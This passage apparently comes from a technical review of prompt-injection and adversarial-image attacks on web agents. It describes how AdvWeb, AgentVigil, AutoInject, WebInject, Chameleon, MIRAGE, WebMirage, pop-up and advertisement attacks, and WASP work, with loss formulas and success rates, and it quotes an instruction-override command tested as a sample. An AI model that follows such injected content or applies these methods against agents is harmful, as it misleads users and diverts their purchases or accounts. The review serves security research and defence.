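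The comparison with other attacks is less informative. Xu and colleagues adapted four methods designed to make chatbots produce forbidden content, including the gradient-based method GCG, and all four scored 0%. The comparison did not include a plain hand-written injection. The 2024 version also gives no success rate for the candidates GPT-4 wrote without fine-tuning, which would have shown how much fine-tuning adds in total.

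Retargeting worked in 98.5% of cases on GPT-4V and in 100.0% on Gemini. Apparently the persuasive part of a text doesn't depend much on the value being promoted, at least when the new value is of the same kind, such as another company or another drug. The substitution changes only that value, so an attacker might well need a new text to target a different element or operation.

Moving the text from after the target element to before it lowered the attack's success rate much more than changing the text's attribute did. On finance sites, only 13 of 50 previously successful attacks (26%) still worked. This suggests that some of the texts depend heavily on their place in the HTML, possibly because every training example had the text after the element. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the attack as robust to such changes.

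EIA showed the opposite pattern, probably because the agent has to choose between the fake field and the real one, and is more likely to choose the fake field when it comes first. In AdvWeb, the agent is still meant to choose the real element, so the hidden text doesn't have to be chosen over anything else.

All these results concern a single step. At the next step, the screenshot would show "NVIDIA" in a box where the user wanted Microsoft, and the agent might notice the mismatch and correct it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that step-level success doesn't measure the risk to a whole task. They used it because agents at the time completed few tasks, even without an attack.

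### What the attacker has to guess

An AdvWeb attacker has to predict more than an EIA attacker, who can plan an attack from the form alone. In the experiments, Xu and colleagues placed each injected text at the element that Mind2Web's recording marks as correct for that step. A real attacker has no such recording, so they must guess which element the agent will use and choose a value that makes sense there and benefits them. For example, text that promotes a company's stock is useless if the agent came to the site to read the news.

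But the attacker probably doesn't need to know the exact request. In both training losses, the model writes its text from the page's HTML alone, and the published examples name the attacker's value but not the user's. The developer of a trading site could therefore use one text against every agent about to enter a stock symbol, whether the user asked for Microsoft or Tesla.

An attacker can guess the agent's next step more easily on some pages than on others. On a medical site with one large search box, the agent will almost certainly type there. A housing site may have separate fields for location, price and number of bedrooms, and which one the agent uses will depend on the user's request. The attacker could put a text beside every field, but Xu and colleagues didn't test pages with several injections or measure how a text affects an agent whose next step is elsewhere on the page.

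The training data require guesswork too, because the attacker has to test the texts on requests like those that real users will make.

### Why invisible text could change the typed value

EIA never obtained the user's whole request with an invisible field. AdvWeb's text was just as invisible, yet it changed what the agent typed in nearly every case. The two papers used the same agent framework and, in these results, the same backbone:

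| Invisible attack on SeeAct with GPT-4V | Chosen element | Typed value | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, one personal detail | attacker's field | the correct value | 70% |
| EIA, whole request | attacker's field | the user's whole request | 0% |
| AdvWeb | correct field | another value of the same kind | 97.5% |

SeeAct's backbone writes "Microsoft" during action generation, before it receives any HTML. If the framework took the value only from that description, using the string parsing that Zheng and colleagues describe, hidden text could not change the value.

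In Liao and colleagues' formula for action grounding, however, the backbone returns all three parts of the action, including the value. It therefore generates the value a second time, after receiving the hidden text, and can change it. AdvWeb most likely takes effect at this step.

Xu and colleagues don't confirm it. Their formula treats the agent as a single function of the screenshot and the HTML. For each attack, their examples show one written action that already contains the attacker's value, but not which stage produced that action. If the wording came from action generation, the backbone must have received the altered HTML at that stage, contrary to the default that Liao and colleagues describe.

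If the change does happen during grounding, leaking the whole request would require the backbone to abandon its earlier plan and enter a long, unrelated passage. AdvWeb requires a much smaller change, because the agent still performs the same operation on the same box and only the company name differs. The published texts are also worded as corrections to the user's request, which gives the backbone an apparent reason to change the name.

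The difference could also come from the effort put into the wording. EIA used a hand-written template to ask for the request, whereas AdvWeb tested thousands of texts on the agent and trained a model on the outcomes. A trained model might find invisible text that extracts the whole request. Neither paper tested this, or whether hand-written text could swap one company for another. EIA's 0% is therefore weak evidence that hidden text can't extract the whole request.

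### AgentVigil: searching without training a model

AdvWeb tests injected texts on the agent in a single round, then trains its model on the results. Some later attacks keep testing new texts on the agent and use each result to choose what to try next.

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), also known as AgentFuzzer, adapts fuzzing, a technique in which software testers feed a program altered inputs until it fails. The tool starts from a collection of injection templates instead of training an attacker model. The templates come from earlier research, online sources and the researchers' own ideas, and have slots for details such as the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal. In each round, the tool selects a template and has GPT-4o-mini shorten, expand or rephrase it, merge it with another, or write a new one in the same style. It then runs the agent with the new text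 on a set of tasks.

The attacker learns only whether the attack succeeded on each task, which gives little guidance on which of many failing texts deserves more work. Wang and colleagues therefore score each text across the whole set of tasks. The score combines the share of tasks on which the text succeeds with a bonus for tasks on which every earlier text had failed. A text that succeeds rarely, but on some of those tasks, can outrank one that succeeds more often on tasks where an earlier text had already worked.

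The tool keeps a tree of which text came from which and uses it to decide what to change next. It adds a second bonus to the scores of texts from little-explored branches, which shrinks as the tool returns to the same branch. The search can then concentrate on promising texts without getting stuck on variations of a single idea.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on web agents with VWA-adv, a set of adversarial tasks built on VisualWebArena. They used only the tasks in which the attacker plants text. In some, the attacker tries to mislead the agent about a property of an object, such as its color. In others, the attacker tries to change what the agent does, for example by having it add an item to the shopping cart.

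On 99 tasks with GPT-4o as the backbone, the benchmark's hand-written attacks succeeded 36% of the time. AgentVigil's starting collection succeeded 54% of the time before any search, and ten rounds of search raised this to 70%. About half of the improvement over the benchmark's attacks came from the better starting collection.

The 70% figure also seems to include every task on which any of the texts found so far succeeds, so an attacker with one attempt should expect a lower rate. The five highest-scoring texts reached 60% on the same tasks. On 100 tasks not used in the search, they reached 59%, compared with 44% for the hand-written attacks.

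Wang and colleagues then tried their texts on a local copy of an online shop from WebArena, an earlier benchmark of working websites. From an ordinary customer account, they posted a product review containing the injected text. The user had asked the agent to find reviewers who praised a screen protector's resistance to fingerprints, a task of more than ten steps. When the agent read the reviews, it went to a web address the attacker had chosen. They demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate. It requires far less access than AdvWeb, whose attacker edits the site's code, but shoppers can read the review too.

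### *Learning to Inject*: rewarding failures that look promising

AdvWeb's training needs some successful texts to start with, and there may be none for tougher targets. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tries to solve this problem with AutoInject, which also trains a model to write the injected text. The paper tests AutoInject only on tool-calling agents, not on web agents. It uses the AgentDojo benchmark, where an agent handles banking, travel, office and Slack tasks by calling functions, such as one that sends an email. The attacker has to make the agent call a particular function with the right details.

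A model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes a suffix to follow a fixed instruction from the attacker. The reward for each suffix has three parts:

R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref

The term r_sec records whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, and r_util records whether it also completed the user's task. r_pref is GPT-4o-mini's estimate of the probability that the new suffix is more effective than the best one so far. α, β and γ are weights, and this β is unrelated to the one in DPO.

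The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several suffixes at once and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four suffixes all fail and the user's task fails too. Without r_pref, every reward is 0, so training doesn't favor any suffix over another. If GPT-4o-mini gives them illustrative preference scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and γ is 1, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The advantages are then roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, and training makes the last two suffixes more likely even though neither worked.

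This signal is only GPT-4o-mini's guess about what would mislead a different model. AutoInject therefore adjusts γ during training so that the guesses help early on but don't outweigh real results once those are available.

The r_util term has no counterpart in AdvWeb, where a successful attack makes the user's task fail by design. AutoInject favors suffixes that let the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's, which would make an attack harder to notice. Attackers can use this optional term only if they can observe whether the user's task succeeded, which Chen and colleagues consider realistic when attackers train in their own environment.

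With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the backbone, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases and the best fixed template in 23.6%. This comparison favors AutoInject because it can test up to 260 suffixes on each combination of user task and attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, a harder target. They gave AutoInject the same number of attempts as an evolutionary search, in which a language model mutates earlier texts much as in AgentVigil. AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases and the evolutionary search in 13.9%.

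Their ablations suggest that training helps more when the target model is harder to attack. On the banking tasks with GPT-4.1-nano, an untrained model that kept its best suggestion succeeded in 90.5% of cases, and the full method succeeded in 97.7%. With GPT-5-nano, the untrained approach reached 17.4% and the full method 36.6%. AdvWeb did not need a reward for promising failures because some of GPT-4's first suggestions already worked against its targets, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5.

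## Adversarial images and page-wide perturbations

A seller on a shopping site may have no access to the page's code but still controls the product photo, which every screenshot-based agent receives. An image attack changes the photo's pixels so slightly that a shopper sees the same product, but the agent's backbone model gives an answer the attacker chose. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, whereas AdvWeb's attacker has to write texts and test them on the agent.

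### From pixels to a chosen answer

An image file stores three color values for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Let x be the image, δ the change the attacker adds, q the rest of the prompt and y* the output the attacker wants. A language model produces text token by token, so the attacker adds up a loss over the tokens of y*:

L(δ) = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ* | x + δ, q, y₁*…yⱼ₋₁*)

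The loss is 0 if the model is certain to write y* and grows as y* becomes less likely. The attacker computes the loss's gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each color value to reduce the loss, and adjusts the image accordingly while keeping the model's weights fixed. Developers use the same calculation to train a model, but they adjust the weights instead of the images.

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small update, often thousands of times:

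δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Here ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size, and the clip function keeps each color value within ε of its original. Most of the tests below use ε = 16/255, so each value can change by at most 16 levels on the 0–255 scale, or about 6% of the full range.

Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A photo of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 color values. Suppose that moving one value by 16 levels in the direction that favors the attacker's answer raises that answer's log-odds by 0.00002. Moving all of them this way would raise the log-odds by 5.4, making the odds about 220 times higher. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and shift the log-odds by about 0.01. Real models don't add up effects this neatly, so the attacker recalculates the gradient after every step.

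### Changing what a photo appears to show

Early image attacks on web agents targeted the model's description of a picture. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced VWA-adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks, some of which AgentVigil later used. The attacker is an ordinary site user who can alter one of their own images. The image fills less than 5% of the screenshot, and each pixel value can change by at most 16/256.

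Some agents on VisualWebArena use a small captioning model to describe each image in words for the backbone. The captioner is often an open model even when the backbone isn't, so an attacker can compute gradients through the captioner alone and optimize an image until the captioner outputs text the attacker chose. That text can be an instruction, in which case the image delivers an indirect prompt injection.

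The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o as the backbone and in 67% with GPT-4V. Most of the failures on GPT-4o therefore came after captioning, when the backbone received the caption together with a screenshot that contradicted it.

If the agent has no open captioner, the attacker needs a substitute for the model they can't inspect. Wu and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its description produce similar vectors. They maximized

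Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))]

where Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos measures the similarity of two vectors. The text z is the description the attacker wants, such as "a white cellphone", and z⁻ is one to move away from, such as "a black cellphone".

GPT-4V described 71% of the resulting images as the attacker wanted. Without the negative description, the figure was 46%, and with only one CLIP model it was between 9% and 31%. The attack also worked better when the researchers optimized the image at a low resolution of 180 pixels. They suggest that a larger image makes it easier for the optimizer to exploit quirks of CLIP that other models don't share.

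The attack was much weaker against a complete agent. It succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o first captioned each image separately, and in 10% when GPT-4o received only the screenshot and page text. In a simplified test with four pictures on a blank background, the success rate was 29% for a 128-pixel image in a 2,048-pixel screenshot and 55% for a 256-pixel image in a 512-pixel screenshot. Adding text about the original picture lowered those rates to 13% and 38%.

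An attack on CLIP can make a black phone look white to the model, but the agent's action still depends on the backbone's output. Later attacks therefore optimize directly for the agent's action.

### Perturbing a whole page

Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) changed the pixels of the entire page in *EnvInjection*, an attack they later renamed WebInject. Their attacker controls the page's source code, has the weights of the agent's backbone model, and usually wants the agent to click one fixed point on the screen.

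The attacker can change the page but not the screenshot, and the two contain different color values. Each monitor has a color profile, a file specifying how it should display colors, and the computer converts the page's raw pixels according to that profile before the agent captures them. Gradients can't pass back through this conversion to the page. When Wang and colleagues optimized a perturbation on the screenshot and added it directly to the raw pixels, it succeeded in 0% of cases.

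They trained a neural network to imitate the conversion for each monitor, using 16,240 pairs of images from before and after it. They also replaced the framework's resizing step with a version that allows gradients through. The attack then minimizes

Σ_p Σ_d Σ_H −log P(a* | p, r(N_d(I + δ)), H)

where I is the rendered page, N_d is the network for monitor d, r is the resizing step, p is a likely user request, H is a made-up history of earlier actions and a* is the attacker's action. Once the optimizer has found δ, code in the page repaints the display with the altered pixels. The original buttons remain on top, fully transparent, so that a person can still use the page.

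On five open models, the agent made the exact click the attacker wanted in 96.3–97.5% of cases, averaged over 212 real and 500 synthetic pages. Visible pop-ups with hand-written instructions succeeded in 34.5% of cases on one model and at most 14.7% on the others. The attack also worked when the user worded the request differently, with the success rate on one set of pages falling from 98.8% to 95.7%.

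Much of WebInject's success probably comes from the number of pixels it can change. A 4K monitor like the one in the main tests displays almost 25 million color values, about 90 times as many as the 300 × 300 photo. The attacker in these tests also has unusually good information, because they optimize a separate perturbation for each combination of page, request and action. As with EIA, ordinary code on the page could already do much of the harm, so WebInject would be most useful to an attacker when the click has to come from the visitor, as with an advertisement that pays per click.

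### Surviving a page that changes

A seller can't rely on the photo appearing in the same place twice. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* illustrates this with two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, where the same product image appears in different positions and among different products and banners. An attack optimized on one screenshot may depend on details that are missing from the next.

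The paper's attack, Chameleon, optimizes the attacker's image on simulated pages. GPT-4o turns a website's code into a template with slots for pictures, titles and prices, and a script fills the slots with randomly chosen items from more than 5,000 collected from the site. Another model writes a plausible user request for each page. Each optimization step uses a new page, with the attacker's image in a new place.

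Chameleon also adds a term to the loss that draws the model's attention to the image:

L_total = L + λ · (A_out / A_in)

A_in is the average attention weight on the parts of the screenshot covered by the attacker's image, A_out is the average on everything else, and λ is 0.3. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Within one attention operation they sum to 1, so more attention to one image leaves less for the rest of the page.

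The effect can be large because the weights depend exponentially on the underlying scores. Suppose a page has 1,000 visual tokens, the attacker's image covers 100 of them, and all have the same score, so the image receives 10% of the attention. If the attack raises the score of the image's tokens by 4, each one counts about 55 times as much as a token elsewhere on the page, and the image receives 86%.

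The attack in Chameleon was meant to make the agent output a command to open a particular web address. Its average success rate over six websites ranged from 16.6% to 50.1%, depending on the model. Two earlier methods reached 3.9–11.1%. One optimized the image without a surrounding page, and the other used 12 hand-made screenshots.

Chameleon's simulated training pages contributed more to its success rate than its attention term did. Replacing them with 100 manually collected screenshots lowered the rate by about 16 percentage points on each of the two models tested, while removing the attention term lowered it by 4.6 points on one model and 7.5 on the other. The main test pages had new pictures and requests but came from the same simulator and templates as the training pages, so the attack might work less well after a site redesign. Chameleon also used a pixel bound of 32/255, twice the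 usual limit.

### A patch in an advertising slot

*MIRAGE* redraws the picture in an advertisement instead of only adding noise to it. An advertiser can do this because nobody knows what the advertisement is supposed to look like, but other image attackers may not have this freedom. The attacker controls a slot of about 300 × 300 pixels in a 720p screenshot, which is roughly a tenth of the area if the screenshot has the standard width of 1,280 pixels.

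The attack redraws an ordinary advertisement using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. It adds some noise to the advertisement, then has the model remove it in 30 steps. At each step, the attack also changes the picture to make the attacker's intended action more likely. Another term favors abrupt changes between steps, on the theory that smooth sequences produce ordinary pictures with little effect on the agent. The attack then adds conventional pixel changes of up to 16/255, but only to the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice them.

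The experiments used 163 steps from Mind2Web, for which Gemini proposed actions that an advertiser might want. For example, a user asks to add a series to a watchlist, but the advertiser wants the agent to click a button in the advertisement. The loss targets SeeAct's action generation stage. With four open models as backbones, 95.0–98.3% of the generated descriptions matched the attacker's action. During action grounding, the agent also chose the button the attacker wanted in 70.2–97.2% of cases.

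*MIRAGE* compares this with a reimplementation of WebInject, since the original code was unavailable. The reimplementation could alter the whole screenshot but got through both stages in only 17.2–75.4% of cases. Differences from the original code may partly explain the result. Another reason is that the goal is harder than causing a click at a fixed point, because SeeAct must first describe the action and then find the matching element.

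With LLaVA-1.6 as the backbone, removing the diffusion part lowered first-stage success from 95.7% to 73.6%. Allowing pixel changes throughout the slot raised success slightly, from 95.7% to 97.4%, but made the image look less natural. The full attack took about an hour per image.

The evidence that people would overlook the patch is less convincing. In the user study, participants chose MIRAGE as the malicious screenshot in only 22 of 300 comparisons, but the other screenshot always contained a rival attack, often with visible text. MIRAGE was less conspicuous than those attacks, but the study didn't test whether people would notice it on its own. In one of the paper's examples, the patch is easy to see against a plain, light background. The attack was also less effective when the agent used a different screen resolution.

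### When "click 3" selects the wrong product

WebInject and Chameleon each train toward the same output on every page. This suits Chameleon's original goal, since a web address means the same thing wherever the image appears, but a fixed output doesn't suit an attacker who wants the agent to choose a particular product, because many frameworks refer to products by temporary labels.

Suppose the attacker sells a guitar. On one rendering of the search results, the framework gives it the label 3. The attacker optimizes the photo until the model reliably answers "click 3". The site then reorders its results, and the guitar gets the label 5:

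| | First rendering | Second rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the attacker's guitar | 3 | 5 |
| Product labeled 3 | the attacker's guitar | a rival's guitar |
| Answer the photo elicits | click 3 | click 3 |
| Product the browser opens | the attacker's guitar | a rival's guitar |
| Answer the attacker needs | click 3 | click 5 |

The photo has the effect the attacker trained it to have in both renderings, so an experiment that scored only the model's text would count both as successes, even though the second rendering gives the sale to a rival.

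WebMirage, an attack by Han and colleagues, trains on many versions of a page and recalculates the target answer for each. It first identifies role slots, places on the page that serve the same purpose and are nearly the same size, such as the product photos in a grid. The researchers labeled the purposes by hand, once per website. WebMirage would never move a product photo into a search box, because the two serve different purposes.

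At each training step, WebMirage recomposes the page. It puts the attacker's photo in a random slot, fills the other slots with pictures of similar items, and rebuilds the list of labels as the framework would. The rest of the page stays the same. The objective is

min over δ of E_{k,z} [L(I(v + δ, k, z), q_k, y_k)]

where v is the attacker's photo, k is its slot and z is the set of rival pictures. I is the resulting screenshot, q_k is the prompt with the rebuilt labels, and y_k is the answer containing the label that the attacker's product has on this version of the page. E is the average over slots and rivals.

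In the guitar example, the target answer is now "click 3" on the first rendering and "click 5" on the second, so a photo that always elicits "3" no longer works well. Suppose, for illustration, that such a photo makes the model answer "3" with a probability of 0.98 on both renderings and "5" with a probability of 0.01 on the second. Counting only the label, the average loss is (0.02 + 4.61)/2, or about 2.3. A photo that makes the model choose the guitar under its current label with a probability of 0.9 each time has a loss of about 0.11. The optimizer therefore favors changes that make the model prefer this product wherever it appears.

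### Training only on the words that reach the browser

WebMirage's other main idea concerns the length of the answer. The framework keeps only the command, but a loss over the whole answer weights every discarded word as much as the label.

Suppose an answer has 88 tokens, of which the framework uses 10. The model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct label and 0.99 to each of the other tokens. The average loss over the whole answer is about 0.04, which looks nearly perfect, although the label will be wrong nine times out of ten. The average loss over only the 10 tokens the framework uses is about 0.24, and almost all of it comes from the label.

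To find those tokens, Han and colleagues analyzed the framework's source code with CodeQL, a tool for tracing how data moves through a program. They started from the variable that holds the model's raw answer and followed it through each operation that trims, searches or splits the text, until it reached the function that controls the browser. If the positions of the surviving tokens are a₁ to a_K, the restricted loss is

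L_action = −(1/K) Σₖ log P(y_{aₖ} | all earlier tokens of y, screenshot, prompt)

This replaces L in the objective above. Across four agent configurations, it shortened the average target from 88.0 tokens to 9.5 and raised the attack success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Training with it took 441 epochs on average, while training on the whole answer hadn't converged after 1,500.

In the training formula, each token follows an explanation that the attacker supplied, but on a real page the model first writes its own explanation, which might support choosing another product. The 91.9% is based on clicks that the browser carried out, so it already accounts for any such failures.

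### WebMirage's results

The tests covered 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 were on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services, and 540 were on VisualWebArena's shop. On the public sites, the researchers replaced one image in their own browser and uploaded nothing.

WebMirage averaged 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the best of three earlier attacks. When the attacker's item was visible but irrelevant to the step, the agent chose it in at most 3.0% of cases, so the photo rarely draws stray clicks that could expose the attack.

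The gap between the two attacks is real, but the comparison favors WebMirage. Han and colleagues limited every image attack to 16/255, half of Chameleon's original bound, and changed Chameleon's goal from opening a web address to clicking a label. They kept that label fixed across training pages, as Chameleon's design implies, so training often rewarded a click on a product other than the attacker's. The 17.4% is therefore Chameleon's result on a task it wasn't built for. Even so, the ablation shows how much matching labels to pages may matter. WebMirage still reached 70.4% when trained on whole answers, as Chameleon is, so the restricted loss accounts for only about 21 of the 74 points between them.

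The headline rate also comes from pages whose arrangement the optimizer had already used. With SeeAct, the rate fell by 1.6–4.8 percentage points on new arrangements in three of the four kinds of website, and by 5.2–8.1 points on home services. In a stricter test on shopping pages with four competing products, the attack succeeded in 97.4% of cases on average when one of the three rivals was new, and in 91.4% when all three were. The largest change of position lowered the rate from 96.8% to 85.6%, and combining that change with new rivals lowered it to 80.0%. Changing positions seems to weaken the attack more than changing rivals does, but the attack clearly doesn't depend on one exact page.

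More room for the perturbation helped in two separate ways:

| Pixel bound (shopping tasks) | Success rate | Photo's share of the screenshot (at 16/255) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 73.2% | 2% | 62.8% |
| 16/255 | 93.8% | 5% | 85.3% |
| 32/255 | 98.9% | 10% | 97.4% |

The researchers optimized a new photo for each size, so the right half of the table doesn't show what happens when a site shrinks a photo that has already been optimized. Small thumbnails may also explain why home services had the lowest rates, between 69.0% and 80.1%. Requests on those pages often depend on written details, such as a babysitter's experience, which gives a photo less influence over the choice.

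The attack's effect usually lasted until the end of the task. With SeeAct, the agent clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. In 265 runs, the agent chose the attacker's item but didn't finish the task. A login page, a pop-up or a loading error stopped 240 of these runs, and in the other 25 the agent moved away from the attacker's item.

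After an AdvWeb attack, the next screenshot would show "NVIDIA" in a box meant for Microsoft. Here, the agent has still chosen a guitar, so it has no obvious reason to go back. The harm is also limited because the attacker's item serves the same purpose as its rivals. It may even meet the user's request, in which case the main victims are the other sellers. The harm to the user is greater if the item is overpriced or fraudulent, or if the agent is choosing a babysitter.

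### White-box access, small models and selected tasks

Except for the CLIP attack, every method here requires the weights of a model inside the agent. VWA-adv's caption attack requires only the captioner's weights. WebInject, Chameleon, MIRAGE and WebMirage require the backbone's weights, so they can't directly target an agent that runs on a company's private model. The CLIP results suggest that optimizing an image on an open model and then using it against a different model is a much weaker attack.

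The white-box attacks were also tested on agents with small backbone models. WebMirage's public-site tests used models with 4 to 34 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and the others used models of similar or smaller size. These results don't show how easily an attacker could steer a much larger model, even with full access to its weights.

WebMirage's success rate also covers only tasks that the agent completed on the clean page while choosing a different item, so we can infer little from it about tasks the agent would have failed anyway. The VWA-adv tasks have a similar bias, since Wu and colleagues kept tasks that their best agent could solve and started each run on the page with the altered image.

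Replacing an image in the researchers' own browser also skips the upload. Shopping sites commonly resize and recompress uploaded photos, and WebMirage's main tests didn't include that step. A seller's photo would need to work as an attack even after those changes.

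## Visible pop-ups, advertisements and persuasive posts

Unlike most of the image attacks, a plain notice on the page requires no hidden code and no access to the weights of a model inside the agent. The attacker publishes something that any visitor can read, such as a warning, an advertisement or a forum post, and the agent treats it as part of its task.

The attackers in this section make little effort to hide their attacks from people. The papers on the first two attacks below argue that visibility hardly matters if nobody is watching the agent. An experienced user would usually ignore a suspicious pop-up and carry on, and an agent working alone should be able to do the same.

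### Pop-ups that name the user's task

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) inserted a text box into the agent's view wherever the screen had room. The box has up to four parts. An "attention hook" sums up the user's request in a few words, and an instruction tells the agent where to click, using coordinates or a tag number. A banner reading "OK" makes the box look like a button. If the agent also receives an accessibility tree, the attacker adds a fourth part, alternative text (normally a written description of an image), which repeats the hook and the instruction.

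This attacker knows a lot, including the user's request and the tag number the framework will give the pop-up. The researchers added the pop-up to the agent's observation rather than to the web page, and clicking it did nothing. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of steps with a pop-up in which the agent clicks the pop-up.

The tests covered five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 72 VisualWebArena tasks, using agents with Set-of-Mark tags, the attack success rate ranged from 62.1% for GPT-4o to 78.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a full desktop computer, it was 80–100%.

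They then changed one part of the pop-up at a time. For GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, the results were:

| Pop-up | Steps on which the agent clicked it |
|---|---|
| Default | 62.1% |
| Half the size | 60.0% |
| Instruction without a tag number | 58.4% |
| Banner reading "ADVERTISEMENT" | 56.7% |
| No alternative text | 42.9% |
| Hook based on a guess at the user's task | 8.0% |
| Hook warning of a virus | 1.1% |
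| No text at all | 0.0% |

The box attracts no clicks by itself, and its size and banner make little difference. The attack depends mostly on naming the user's task. An attacker who has to guess the task from the rest of the screen loses most of the effect, so the 62.1% applies to an attacker who knows much more than an ordinary advertiser would. The virus warning did far better on OSWorld with GPT-4-Turbo, where the agent clicked it in 58.3–90.0% of steps, so text unrelated to the task can also be effective.

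Even a low click rate per step can add up over a long task. If an agent clicks a pop-up on 8% of steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one click in five steps is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. Zhang, Yu and Yang found that when agents clicked on fewer than 20% of steps, the share of tasks with at least one click was usually several times higher than the per-step rate.

### Advertisements that claim to be in the way

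An advertiser can't know the user's request or the tag numbers. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an attack that needs neither. The attacker can supply text, images and a link, but no scripts, and can't test the advertisement on the agent beforehand. The advertisement claims to be covering content that the agent needs for its task and offers a button to close it. The button is the advertiser's link, and the attack counts as successful if the agent clicks it.

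When agents received both an accessibility tree and a screenshot, the attack succeeded in 93.5% of VisualWebArena cases against GPT-4o, 67.1% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.7% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all the agents and settings tested, success rates ranged from 31.5% to 94.0% on VisualWebArena and from 21.6% to 96.2% on OSWorld. The lowest rates on OSWorld were against UI-TARS, a small model built for operating computer screens.

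The researchers compared their text with four others in the same format:

| Advertisement | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to block needed content | 93.5% | 66.7% |
| Virus warning | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Guess at the user's task | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Command to drop all earlier instructions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary coffee advertisement | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither agent clicked on the coffee advertisement or obeyed a blunt command, but both often cleared an obstacle. Almost any task can run into an obstacle, which probably explains how this attacker did so well without knowing the user's request.

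Closing an advertisement that covers a page is also sensible. The agent's mistake is trusting a false button, and many people might do the same, though Wang and colleagues didn't test any people. The click usually didn't stop the agent from completing the user's task. GPT-4o completed 45.8% of its tasks with the advertisement present and 44.9% without it.

A better guess at what visitors want can still help when the attacker combines it with the claim about an obstacle. The researchers had GPT-4o look at a site's homepage, suggest several likely requests and work them into the text. This raised the attack's success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.7% to 77.3%. GPT-4o was already so vulnerable that the rate against it rose by only about one percentage point.

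Size mattered more for advertisements than for pop-ups. An advertisement covering 8% of the screen succeeded in 94.0% of cases in one setting, and a version covering 4% succeeded in 38.0%. Success with banners reached 77.3%. Wang and colleagues argue that advertising platforms check content fairly leniently, but they used a mock server to deliver their advertisements and never submitted one to a real platform. A reviewer could probably catch a false close button.

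### Posts that start an attack but rarely finish it

Clicking an advertisement does little harm unless something harmful happens on the next page. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) instead gives attackers goals that are harmful in themselves, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on their account. The benchmark uses working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers manage software projects. The attacker has an ordinary account and can publish posts, comments and issues (bug reports or requests on GitLab), but can't change the layout or edit what other people wrote.

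The researchers checked that each of the 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on Reddit, was achievable on the site. They paired the goals with simple user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and wrote the injected text by hand. One version of the text mentions the user's task, and another would suit any task.

WASP's intermediate ASR is the share of runs in which the agent leaves the user's task and starts on the attacker's, which GPT-4o judges from the agent's reasoning and actions. Its end-to-end ASR is the share of runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, which a fixed rule checks from the final state.

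| Backbone | Started the attacker's task | Achieved the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |

An agent may have to take many correct actions in a row to complete an attack, even if a single click can start it. To make the attacker an owner of a project, for example, an agent would have to open the right settings page, enter a name, choose a role and confirm. It would also have to remember the instruction it read on another page. Some agents in the tests had no memory of earlier pages, so the researchers wrote a version of the instruction that would stay in view after the agent followed a link.

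Evtimov and colleagues call the result "security by incompetence", because the agents failed at the attacker's task without recognizing the attack. Such protection would disappear as agents improved. The reasoning model o1 had the highest rate in both columns, but it ran in a different framework from the Claude models and GPT-4o, which may explain the difference. In RedTeamCUA's later results, a Claude agent completed most of the injected attacks, which is stronger evidence of this risk.

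The low completion rates may also reflect weak attacks. *ceLLMate (2025)*, a paper on restricting browser agents' actions, criticizes WASP for using fixed texts and only two user tasks per site. The rates also come from few cases. The published percentages are consistent with 84 cases per model, which would mean GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal once and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times.

An unfinished attack is hard to interpret. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes a tool that searches for injections automatically, also separates partial attacks from complete ones. Its partial attacks include runs that stopped because of the model's safety training, its lack of skill or some obstacle on the site, and only safety training is a reason to trust the agent.

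### Emails, chat messages and longer instructions

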